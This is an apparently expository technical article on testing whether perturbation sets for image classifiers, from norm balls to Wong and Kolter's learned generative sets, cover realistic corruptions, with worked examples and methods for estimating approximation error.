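# Testing whether a perturbation set contains realistic perturbed inputs

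## What a perturbation set is and what it should contain

A perturbation set is the collection of altered versions of an input on which a machine-learning model should behave as it does on the original. For a photograph of a frog, the set might contain blurred, dimmed or foggy versions of the photograph. For a sentence, it might contain rewordings that keep the meaning. Researchers write the set as S(x), where x is the original input. They need it because trained models are brittle. An image classifier with excellent accuracy on clean photographs can change its answer because of bad weather, or after an edit to the pixels that no person would notice. A model that keeps its answer under such changes is robust, but "robust" has a definite meaning only once S(x) specifies which changes count.

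Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the set to define what an attacker may do. An attack searches S(x) for the member x' with the highest loss ℓ(h(x'), y), where h is the classifier, y is the correct label, and ℓ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Robust training adjusts the model's weights to minimize this highest loss, averaged over the data. If this average gets close to zero, no alteration in the set fools the model.

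Even if an attack fails to change a model's answer, a better attack might succeed. Certification avoids this problem by proving that the answer stays the same on every member of S(x). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) treats the certificate as a yes-or-no decision about the whole set. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks built for certification, cautions that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

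Attack, training and certification all take S(x) as given. If S(x) contains no foggy versions of x, the attack does not search them, training does not include them, and the proof does not cover them.

### Norm balls

Most of this work uses the norm ball, which is the set of all inputs whose difference from x has a norm of at most a fixed radius ρ:

S(x) = {x' : ‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ρ}

The norm measures the size of the change. For p = 2 it is the straight-line distance, with each pixel value as one coordinate. For p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes, and for p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), for instance, tests image models within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, so each pixel value may change by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

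Norm balls are convenient because a computer can quickly check whether a point is inside one and move an outside point to the nearest point inside. They remain common. For example, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) verifies networks over ℓ∞ balls, following earlier work on the same task. But Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ ball as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and they suggested research into better notions of similarity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the choice of norm and radius as a modelling assumption.

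In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued more bluntly that these rules do not match real security problems. One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright check. That person can crop the picture or film a television screen, which changes the pixels enormously but does not bother the viewers. Gilmer and colleagues also describe attackers who can submit an input of their own making. A perturbation set is the wrong tool for those cases because there is no original input x to perturb.

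Even when there is an original input, the radius of the ball around it is hard to choose. Locus Lab, Zico Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in a blog post that a small ball often leaves out some of the desired perturbations, while a ball large enough to include them all often includes an unreasonable number of other inputs.

### Perturbed pairs and learned sets

Nobody has an equation for how a kitchen looks when the sun moves. One can photograph the kitchen twice, though, and that gives a perturbed pair (x, x̃): an input and an observed altered version of it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, proposed to learn S(x) from such pairs. (Wong and Kolter published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021.) Their learned perturbation set consists of the outputs of a trained generator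 g:

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

The latent vector z is a list of numbers that determines which alteration g applies to x. In one such set, gradually changing z takes a photograph from foggy to blurred to coarsely pixelated. The bound ε is the latent radius and fixes the size of the set. The latent vectors within this radius still form a ball, but the generator turns them into a far less regular collection of pictures.

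Wong and Kolter take the generator from a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three networks. During training, the encoder receives a pair (x, x̃) and estimates which latent vectors would turn x into x̃. The decoder receives x and a latent vector and produces the altered image. The prior network receives only x and estimates which latent vectors are plausible. The ball of radius ε is defined in standardised coordinates, and the prior network's estimate shifts and stretches it for each input. The formula above includes that step in g.

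Competitions that compare verification tools have since started to use learned sets. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a task in which a tool must certify a handwritten-digit classifier on every image that a generator produces from a ball of latent vectors. The perturbation in this task is shear, a sideways slant.

### The necessary subset property

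Anyone can read off from its formula what a norm ball contains. With a trained generator one has to check. Wong and Kolter's criterion for this is the necessary subset property, or "coverage" for short. A set S(x) has it for a perturbed pair (x, x̃), at approximation error at most δ, if

there is an x' in S(x) with d(x', x̃) < δ.

Here x̃ is the observed altered input, x' is a member of the set, d measures the distance between two inputs, and δ is the tolerance, which the tester picks. The approximation error is the distance from x̃ to the nearest member of S(x), so coverage holds when this error is below δ. For a learned set, the error is the smallest value of d(g(z, x), x̃) over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, and the tester can estimate it with the encoder or by searching over z. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still uses this condition, restating it for a learned set as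 the existence of a small latent vector whose output lies close to x̃.

Coverage matters because, if x̃ belongs to S(x), the worst loss over S(x) is at least as high as the loss on x̃, so a model that does well on the whole set also does well on x̃. If the nearest member of S(x) is only close to x̃, the argument also requires that the model's answer not change between the two.

The pair in the definition has to come from a source other than the set under test. Wong and Kolter remark that norm balls naturally have zero approximation error, but Locus Lab's post clarifies that this holds for observed ℓp perturbations, which the ball describes by construction. It does not hold for fog. The source of the pairs also limits what passing the test shows. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites earlier evidence that, for models trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions is only weakly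 correlated with robustness to natural shifts in the data. A set that covers fog added by an image filter therefore still has to be tested on photographs of real fog.

The choice of d matters as much as the choice of δ. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences, is about 0.005 if every number is off by 0.07, a faint haze, or if five black pixels turn pure white. Both changes also have an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9, because ℓ2 distance is the square root of the product of 3,072 and the mean squared error. The ℓ∞ distance, however, is 0.07 for the haze and 1 for the white dots. So a reported error of 0.005 is hard to interpret without knowing the distance, the scale of the pixel values and the size of the picture.

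None of these distances follows human judgement closely. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, repeat the accepted view that a small ℓp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The obvious alternative is a perceptual distance such as DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity. However, Muthukumar and colleagues warn that all such neural distances are open to adversarial attack. The search for the nearest x' could therefore end at an image that the distance wrongly rates as close to x̃ but that looks nothing like it.

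### A two-pixel example

Suppose a picture has two grey pixels, x = (0.5, 0.5), and a generator with a single latent number adds the same amount to both: g(z, x) = (0.5 + z, 0.5 + z), with |z| ≤ 0.2. Its outputs form a set of brightness changes. Let d be mean squared error and δ be 0.02.

Suppose the observed perturbed image is a brighter version, x̃ = (0.6, 0.6). The generator reproduces it exactly with z = 0.1, so the approximation error is 0 and the pair passes. Now suppose a shadow darkens the right-hand pixel instead, giving x̃ = (0.5, 0.1). The generator's closest output is (0.3, 0.3), at z = −0.2, with an error of 0.04, so this pair fails. Testing only brightened pictures would not reveal this failure, however many were tested. Averaging can also hide it, because with ten brightened pictures for every shadowed one, the mean approximation error is below 0.004.

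Something similar happens in a perturbation set that Wong and Kolter trained on twelve kinds of image corruption. The encoder places each kind at its own range of distances from the centre of the latent ball. If the ball's radius is reduced from their usual 28 to 5, the set keeps all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. They judged this from where the encoder places each image. That evidence is indirect, because another latent vector inside the smaller ball might still produce something close to a foggy image.

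The brightened picture also shows why an approximation error needs a baseline. The baseline is the distance d(x, x̃), called the unchanged-input error here. For this picture it is only 0.01, so a set containing only x would have passed at δ = 0.02. A set is useful for a pair only if it contains a point closer to x̃ than x is, and a tolerance above the unchanged-input error tests very little. A norm ball always contains x, so it can never do worse than this baseline, but a learned set can because it may not contain x. The six measures Wong and Kolter list for evaluating a learned set don't include the unchanged-input error, so it should be reported alongside their figures.

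### Sets that contain too much

Coverage is necessary for a useful perturbation set, but not sufficient. If S(x) is the set of all possible inputs, it passes every coverage test, because it contains every x̃ and the approximation error is zero for any pair. Locus Lab raises this objection to its own criterion. Such a set is useless because a model that is robust over it must give the same answer to every input.

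Wong and Kolter add a second criterion, the sufficient likelihood property, which requires real perturbations to be probable under the set as well as present in it. It applies to a probabilistic version of S(x), in which one draws z from a distribution p_ε over the latent ball and g(z, x) sets the parameters θ of a distribution p_θ over pictures. The property holds at level λ if the density of x̃ under p_θ, averaged over draws of z, is at least λ. In a CVAE, the density for a given z falls as the squared distance between g(z, x) and x̃ grows, so a small average squared distance guarantees a minimum likelihood. Wong and Kolter report this average, the expected approximation error, as their measure of the property.

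Locus Lab's worked example shows the gap between the two measures. For one frog photograph and its twelve corrupted versions, the nearest members of the learned set lie within a mean squared error of 0.002, and random members average 0.017. (The post fits the generator to those same twelve pictures, so neither number shows how the set would do on a new photograph.)

Sufficient likelihood, which Locus Lab presents as the guard against a set that contains too much, only partly prevents this. It constrains how probability is spread over the members, while an attacker looks for the worst member, however improbable. The over-approximation error measures how bad that member can be, as the largest distance from x̃ to anything in S(x). Wong and Kolter show that a low average does not keep this error small. Their example is a function that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². As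 a grows, the function's average under a normal distribution approaches zero while its peak rises without limit.

For the two-pixel set, with z uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, the four quantities are as follows.

| Mean squared error | Brighter picture (0.6, 0.6) | Shadow on the right (0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged-input error | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| Approximation error | 0 | 0.040 |
| Expected approximation error | 0.023 | 0.093 |
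| Over-approximation error | 0.090 | 0.200 |

Even though the set contains the brighter picture exactly, a random member of the set is further from that picture on average than the unchanged original is. A high over-approximation error is not a defect in itself. A set of rotations should contain the same digit turned 45 degrees to the left and 45 degrees to the right, and those two images are far apart. Wong and Kolter therefore report the error to show how far members of the set can be from a given perturbed input, and do not try to minimise it.

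When defending against attacks, they prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, because a small set understates what the attacker can do. But Muthukumar and colleagues observe that once S(x) is large enough to include a picture whose true class has changed, a classifier that is stable over the whole set must mislabel that picture.

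## Norm balls measured against blur, brightness and movement

A short formula gives the exact member of a norm ball closest to an observed picture x̃, without an encoder or search. Anyone with a pair of pictures can therefore calculate how far x̃ is from the ball.

### The error in closed form

Take the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x, with ℓ2 distance as the measure of error. If x̃ lies inside the ball, the error is zero. If it lies outside, the closest member is the point where the straight line from x to x̃ leaves the ball. That point is ε away from x, so

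approximation error = max(0, ‖x̃ − x‖₂ − ε).

No other member of the ball is closer to x̃. Every member is within ε of x, so by the triangle inequality its distance from x̃ is at least ‖x̃ − x‖₂ − ε.

In an ℓ∞ ball, each pixel value can change by up to ε whatever the other values do. The closest member moves every value towards its counterpart in x̃ and stops after ε or on arrival, whichever comes first. For a picture with m values, the mean squared error that remains is

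approximation error = (1/m) Σᵢ max(0, |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε)².

Squaring the ℓ2 ball's error and dividing by m puts it on the same scale. In practice, researchers also require every value in an altered picture to be between 0 and 1. This requirement changes neither formula, because each value of the closest member lies between the original value and the observed one.

Wong and Kolter say that norm balls have zero approximation error. The formulas show that this is true exactly when the change from x to x̃ has a norm of at most ε. For pairs that come from a camera, one has to measure that norm.

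### A brighter picture, a shifted edge and a blurred one

Suppose we brighten a 32 by 32 colour photograph by adding 0.2 to each of its 3,072 values. None starts above 0.8, so none exceeds the maximum of 1 afterwards. The unchanged-input error is 0.2², or 0.04.

The usual radii for pictures of this size are 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ ball allows 0.031 of the required 0.2 change at every value, which leaves a gap of 0.169 and a mean squared error of 0.0284. The ℓ2 norm of the full change is 0.2 × √3072, or about 11.1. Subtracting the radius of 0.5 leaves about 10.6, a mean squared error of about 0.0365. The closest picture in the ℓ∞ ball therefore removes 29% of the unchanged input's error, and the closest picture in the ℓ2 ball removes 9%. Covering the full change takes a radius of 0.2 in ℓ∞ (about six times the usual radius) or 11.1 in ℓ2 (about 22 times).

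Allowing a tolerance of δ = 0.005 reduces the radius the ℓ∞ ball needs only to about 0.2 − √0.005, or 0.129, which is 33 of the 255 steps. The ℓ2 ball still needs a radius of about 7.2.

Movement is harder to cover with an ℓ∞ ball. Suppose the left half of the picture is black and the right half is white, and the camera turns slightly so that the edge moves one pixel to the right. One column of 32 pixels goes from white to black, which changes 96 values by 1, the full range, and leaves the other 2,976 unchanged. An ℓ∞ ball around the original picture needs a radius of 1 to contain the shifted picture exactly, and a ball of that radius around any picture contains every possible picture.

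A one-pixel shift needs an ℓ∞ radius equal to the largest difference between neighbouring pixels in the direction of movement. This is 1 for a perfectly sharp edge between black and white, but only 0.1 for an edge that fades from black to white in ten equal steps. Photographs with fine detail have some sharp edges, and one is enough to require a large radius for the whole picture.

A three-pixel horizontal blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its left and right neighbours. On the same sharp edge, it changes the two columns beside the edge by a third and leaves everything else the same.

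| | Every value up by 0.2 | Edge shifted by one pixel | Edge blurred over three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged-input error | 0.0400 | 0.0313 | 0.0069 |
| Approximation error, ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 | 0.0284 | 0.0293 | 0.0057 |
| Approximation error, ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 | 0.0365 | 0.0281 | 0.0055 |
| ℓ∞ radius for zero error | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| ℓ2 radius for zero error | 11.1 | 9.8 | 4.6 |

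The ℓ∞ ball does better on the brighter picture because it allows all the values to change at once. The ℓ2 ball does slightly better on the other two because its whole radius can be used on a few values. Neither comes close to covering any of the three. At δ = 0.01 both balls would pass on the blurred edge, but that tolerance is larger than the error of the unchanged input.

ℓ2 radii also depend on the size of the picture. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same rise of 0.2 has an ℓ2 norm of about 78 instead of 11, while its ℓ∞ norm is still 0.2.

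### Norms of published corruptions

Benchmarks of corrupted pictures make it possible to check these sums against less artificial changes. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-10-C contains its test pictures with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, each at five levels of severity. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the average ℓ2 distance between clean and corrupted pictures for all 75 combinations. These are eleven of the fifteen kinds:

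| Corruption | Average ℓ2 distance, lowest severity | Average ℓ2 distance, highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| Pixelation | 1.25 | 3.04 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 9.51 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 |
| Snow | 2.92 | 12.17 |
| Frost | 6.86 | 10.26 |
| Elastic distortion | 7.37 | 4.76 |

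Only one of the 75 averages is below the usual radius of 0.5, namely the mildest defocus blur. All the others are above 1.

Even noise mostly falls outside the norm ball, although Wong and Kolter describe such balls as capturing unstructured random noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has an ℓ2 norm of about σ × √3072 on these images. A ball of radius 0.5 therefore contains such noise only up to a σ of about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps in pixel value. The mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is more than four times as large.

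These distances also give a rough score for the ℓ2 ball on the twelve corruptions that Wong and Kolter used (blur, weather and digital, at the highest severity). If every picture is at the average distance for its corruption, the unchanged-input error is about 0.020, and the ball of radius 0.5 reduces it to about 0.018. This assumption can only understate the mean squared error, because the average of squares is never below the square of the average. Wong and Kolter report 0.005 for their learned set. The gap is wide, though the comparison is loose because they may have generated their corrupted pictures slightly differently.

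For larger photographs, Muthukumar and colleagues list ℓ∞ norms for one picture of a lionfish from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They applied 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, at the highest severity. Brightness has the lowest norm, at 0.47. JPEG compression has a norm of 0.51, fog 0.61, defocus blur 0.64 and motion blur 0.66. A common radius for ImageNet is 4/255, about 0.016, so a ball would need about thirty times that radius to contain even the brightness change. They also tried 30 corruptions from a second benchmark. The smallest, a faint pattern of concentric waves, has a norm of 0.12, more than seven times the common radius. One photograph is a small sample, but an ℓ∞ norm depends only on the value that changes most, and most photographs have at least one value that a strong corruption changes a lot.

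A norm is also a poor guide to how badly a corruption damages a picture. Kireev and colleagues found that the ℓ2 distance for elastic distortion falls as the severity rises. They also found that brightness and fog have similar ℓ2 distances, yet fog lowers a classifier's accuracy much more. In their measurements, LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's responses to the original and corrupted pictures, followed the classifier's error rates more closely than ℓ2 distance did for every group of corruptions except noise.

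### What a larger ball lets in

Enlarging an ℓ∞ ball to include more corruptions stops being useful at a radius of 0.5. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the ball of radius 0.5 around any picture contains the same uniform grey image. A model whose answer is constant within each of these balls must therefore give every picture the same answer. Eighteen of the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions of the lionfish picture need a radius above 0.5.

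The ℓ2 ball has a similar problem. A low-contrast picture whose values each differ from mid-grey by 0.2 is at an ℓ2 distance of 11.1 from the blank grey rectangle, which is exactly the radius needed to include the brighter picture. Brightening that picture and erasing it are therefore perturbations of the same ℓ2 size.

Conflicts between classes can begin at a much smaller radius. Suppose two pictures with different labels are a distance D apart. Once the radius reaches D/2, the point halfway between them lies in both balls, and no classifier can give it both labels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a data set r-separated if pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled training pictures in four image collections. The last column below gives half that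 distance, which is the radius at which the first two balls with different labels meet.

| Collection | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of its classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

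For CIFAR-10, a ball needs a radius of 0.2 to include the brighter picture, nearly double the 0.106 at which the first conflict appears. For SVHN, even a uniform rise of 0.05 exceeds the radius at which the first conflict appears. That radius was calculated without three bad examples, including a picture that appears twice with different labels. If the duplicate is included, the smallest distance between pictures with different labels is zero, and no radius is free of conflict.

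Below these limits, robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest picture in any class. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and someone changes a picture by less than r. The changed picture is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct. The proof assumes access to every picture that could occur in each class, but the measured distances come from finite collections, and a new photograph could be closer to another class than any photograph in those collections is.

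The smallest distance is a poor guide to how far apart an ordinary pair of pictures is. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) notes that the ℓ∞ distance between two examples is nearly always close to 1, and therefore measures the distance between classes in ℓ2. At a radius of 0.2, the ball around a CIFAR-10 training picture contains no training picture from another class. Conflicts arise only at points between pictures from different classes, and only when those pictures are less than 0.4 apart. A moderately large ball therefore causes conflicts for only some pictures, and more are affected as the radius grows.

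Muthukumar and colleagues make four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, each scaled to the same ℓ∞ norm, 240/255. The picture still shows a rose hip after Gaussian noise, motion blur or stronger colour saturation, but the fourth change turns it into a picture of another class. Since the norms are equal, no ℓ∞ radius can include the first three changes and exclude the fourth. The researchers also apply 30 types of corruption, each at five severities, to 5,000 ImageNet pictures and compare the average norms with those of changes that turn one class into another. Any ℓ∞ threshold low enough to exclude the class changes also excludes several harmless corruptions. A norm ignores the direction of a change, so they propose projected displacement, a measure that takes direction into account.

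Enlarging the ball also makes its other members less like the observed picture. For every member x + u, the ball also contains its mirror image x − u. The average squared distance from x̃ to these two members is the squared distance from x̃ to x plus the squared size of u. So, ignoring the pixel limits at 0 and 1, random members of a norm ball are on average further from x̃ than the unchanged picture is, for any corruption and radius. For the brighter picture, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 has an approximation error of zero, but its expected approximation error is 0.053 when all members are equally likely. Its over-approximation error is 0.16, four times the unchanged-input error.

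### The case for norm balls

Norm balls are still useful because they are defined exactly. Everything above took only arithmetic, with no generator to train and no doubt about which pictures belong to the set. Muthukumar and colleagues want to replace norm balls but still call them a natural starting point, partly because norm balls do not depend on the task. They also point to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under norm-bounded attacks. Such a ranking requires everyone to use the same set, which is easy when a norm and a radius define it.

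Small norm balls are also a reasonable minimal requirement. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, no pixel value changes by more than eight steps out of 255, and Yang and colleagues found that the classes are far enough apart that balls around images from different classes don't overlap. A model that changes its answer inside such a ball has therefore made a mistake that can't be blamed on an ambiguous picture. That is true even though the ball covers few realistic perturbations, but the poor coverage does mean that a model that passes the test may still fail in fog.

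Kireev and colleagues make the more surprising argument that training on a ball can help with corruptions far outside it. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with attacks at various radii, then measured its accuracy on the corrupted pictures of CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% |
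| ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% |

The average corruption has an ℓ2 norm more than ten times that training radius of 0.1, so coverage cannot explain the gain. More coverage does not increase the gain either. At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted pictures was 73.8%, slightly below standard training. The larger ball contains everything in the smaller one, so its approximation error is never higher, yet the resulting model was nine percentage points less accurate. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to a loss of accuracy on clean pictures, which carries over to corrupted ones.

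Each radius was chosen by its results on the test corruptions, which could overstate the method's performance, but choosing it on a separate group of corruptions led to the same results.

It is less clear why a tiny ball helps. Ford and colleagues had earlier linked the two kinds of robustness for Gaussian noise by showing that moving a classifier's nearest mistake further away also increases the average distance to its mistakes. Kireev and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with other corruptions. They also compared training on the ball with training on random noise of a fixed strength. In high dimensions, nearly all such noise has the same ℓ2 norm, about 2.8 in their experiment, so the training pictures lie on a thin shell around x. The resulting model reached 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C. It did worse on fainter noise than on the strength it had trained with, a weakness near the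 centre that training against the worst member of a ball avoids.

Moderate radii also worked best in other experiments. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports results for ResNet-18 models trained at radii from 1 to 12. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 51.3% without robust training to 84.6% at radius 3, then fell to 73.2% at radius 12. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the distance between classes did not predict the best radius. The best overall accuracy came at less than a fifth of the radius based on class separation for CIFAR-10, and at about twice the radius calculated the same way for a two-dimensional data set.

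The benefit varies by corruption. In the experiments by Kireev and colleagues, the best ℓ2 radius was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell even at the smallest radius they tried. AugMix, which trains on blends of several random edits of each picture, outperformed training on a ball in the same comparison, reaching 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C. In Wong and Kolter's tests, norm-trained models also beat standard training on their corruptions but did worse than models trained on the learned set.

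On larger photographs the advantage nearly disappears. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ training can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially for fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues object that such studies used published models without adjusting the radius. When they adjusted it, on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 47.5% to 48.4% with ℓ2 training and to 47.7% with ℓ∞ training. A better radius therefore prevents the loss of accuracy but yields little improvement. The same models did no better than standard training on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes, and slightly worse on a collection of difficult natural photographs.

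## Estimating the error when the true perturbations are known

A learned perturbation set has no formula for its closest member to a given perturbed input, so the tester has to estimate the approximation error with the encoder or with a search. Either estimate can be wrong, and errors are easiest to see on data where the right answer is known. Wong and Kolter therefore started with MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and with two kinds of perturbation that have exact definitions.

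The first perturbation is noise that changes each pixel value by at most 0.3, so the true set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. For the second, a program rotates the digit by up to 45 degrees in either direction, rescales it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and puts it at a random place in a frame of 42 by 42 pixels. Four numbers describe any such change: the angle, the scale and two coordinates.

These perturbations are useful for testing, even though nobody needs a learned set for them and Wong and Kolter say the exact set will always be better. A program can make as many perturbed pairs as the tester wants, and the true set has an approximation error of zero on all of them. Any error the tester finds therefore comes from the learned set or from the way the error was measured.

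### The encoder bound

The encoder's guess at the latent vector is a natural place to look for a close member. For one pair, the calculation has four steps:

1. The encoder takes the pair and returns its central guess, the latent vector μ(x, x̃). The prior network returns a centre μ(x) and a spread σ(x), with one number in each for every latent coordinate.
2. The tester rescales the guess by the prior: u = (μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x).
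3. If u is longer than the latent radius ε, the tester shortens it to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection into the latent ball.
4. The tester undoes the rescaling, z = u·σ(x) + μ(x), decodes z, and measures the mean squared error between the output and x̃.

The result is the encoder bound. It takes one pass through each network.

Step 3 needs a value for ε. Wong and Kolter's rule is to compute u for every pair in a validation set, which plays no part in training, and to take the greatest length:

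ε = maxᵢ ‖(μ(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ) − μ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ)‖₂

The ball then contains the encoder's estimate for every validation pair, so the projection changes only the estimates for new pairs that fall outside it. A single unusual pair can determine the size of the whole set, which Wong and Kolter accept because they prefer a set that is too large. How well the rule holds for new pairs depends on the number of validation pairs. For the moved digits, which have 128 latent numbers, the rule gives a radius of 14. A random draw from the prior network's distribution is usually about √128, or 11.3, from the centre, so this ball leaves out very little of what the generator is likely to produce.

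The encoder's guess is rarely the best one available, because a single network has to produce guesses for every pair. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) studied this in ordinary variational autoencoders, which have no second input x. They compared the encoder's guess for a picture with the best guess of the same form, found by optimising for that picture alone. They call the difference the amortisation gap and measure it in nats, a unit of log-likelihood. On MNIST the gap was 1.34 nats, about half of the model's total shortfall of 2.77. On a simplified version of CIFAR-10 it was 37.47 nats of a total shortfall of 52.22. A larger encoder reduced the MNIST gap only to 1.11 nats.

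Nats don't convert into squared pixel error, so we can't use these figures to predict how loose the encoder bound will be, but they suggest it gets looser on harder pictures. The usual remedy, which *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) also describes, is to start from the network's estimate and refine it for each example.

### Searching from the encoder's guess

Wong and Kolter refine the encoder's guess with 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of size ε/20. Each step moves u in the direction that reduces the error fastest, then pulls it back to the edge of the ball if it has left. If each step has length exactly ε/20, as in their attacks on classifiers, the search can travel two and a half times the radius, enough to cross the whole ball.

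Steps of a fixed length tend to jump back and forth across a minimum instead of settling in it, so the tester should keep the lowest error found at any step, including the starting point. The PGD error can then never be higher than the encoder bound. Wong and Kolter don't mention this precaution in their description, and the demonstration code in Locus Lab's post returns the latent vector from the last step.

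That code also starts from a random latent vector, because the option to start from the encoder's guess is switched off. It uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts its own step sizes. On the post's frog pictures, the mean squared error fell from 0.0165 at the start to 0.0038 after ten steps and 0.0017 at the fiftieth. It still fell by about 7% over the last nine steps, so a longer search would probably have found closer pictures. Cremer and colleagues ran their own per-picture optimisation much longer, stopping only when ten successive blocks of 100 steps had brought no improvement.

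### A search that stops in the wrong place

More steps don't always help. Take a picture with two pixels, on a scale where −1 is black, 0 is mid-grey and 1 is white, and a generator with one latent number:

g(z) = (z, z²), with |z| ≤ 1

If we plot the first pixel across and the second upwards, the members of this set form a bowl. It runs from (−1, 1) down to (0, 0) and back up to (1, 1). Let the observed picture be x̃ = (0.1, 1), which lies above the bowl and slightly to the right of its middle. The squared distance from x̃ to a member is

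f(z) = (z − 0.1)² + (z² − 1)².

Its slope, 4z³ − 2z − 0.2, is zero at three places. The squared error has a local minimum of 0.614 near z = 0.753, on the right side of the bowl, and another of 0.896 near z = −0.65, on the left side. Between them, it rises to a local maximum of 1.020 near z = −0.10.

If the encoder outputs z = −0.4, the encoder bound is 0.956. With steps of 0.05, which is ε/20 for this set, PGD reaches −0.65 after five steps and alternates between −0.65 and −0.70 for the other forty-five. Its best error is 0.896 and its last is 0.900. It can't reach the better minimum because that lies past a local maximum at −0.10, and PGD only steps in the direction that locally reduces the error. A tester with a tolerance of δ = 0.7 would record a failure, even though the set contains a picture with an error of 0.614.

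Restarting from several random points makes this less likely. About 45% of possible starting points lie to the left of the hump, so five independent random starts all end on the wrong side about 2% of the time. With real generators, each restart can be slow. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) reports that finding the latent vector for a single MNIST picture by gradient descent takes several minutes on average and may need multiple restarts.

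The encoder and the search each produce one member of S(x), regardless of the number of restarts. The approximation error is the distance from x̃ to the closest member, so the distance to either of these members is an upper bound on it. If either distance is below δ, coverage holds for this pair, and anyone can confirm it by decoding the latent vector and measuring again. A distance above δ shows only that the method failed to find a close enough member.

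The over-approximation error has the opposite bias. Wong and Kolter estimate it by running PGD from a random point to find the member furthest from x̃. PGD may miss a more distant member, so their published values are lower bounds. The expected approximation error is an average over random members, so it has no such bias. Five draws per pair were enough to give them stable averages over the test set.

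### Proving that nothing closer exists

Proving that a pair fails requires ruling out every latent vector, including untested ones. This is easy for the bowl because its output moves by at most √(1 + 4z²) per unit of change in z, which never exceeds √5, or about 2.236. Such a limit on how fast a function's output can change is called a Lipschitz constant.

We now measure the distance to x̃ at 101 values of z, spaced 0.02 apart from −1 to 1. Every possible z is within 0.01 of one of these values, so every member of the set is within 0.01 × √5 = 0.0224 of a measured picture. The closest measured picture, at z = 0.76, is 0.7836 from x̃. Therefore no member can be closer to x̃ than 0.7836 − 0.0224 = 0.7612, so the squared error is at least 0.579.

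The true error is thus between 0.579 and 0.614. The pair certainly fails at δ = 0.5 and passes at δ = 0.7. This grid is too coarse to determine the result at δ = 0.6, but a spacing of 0.005 raises the lower bound to 0.605, which shows that the pair fails.

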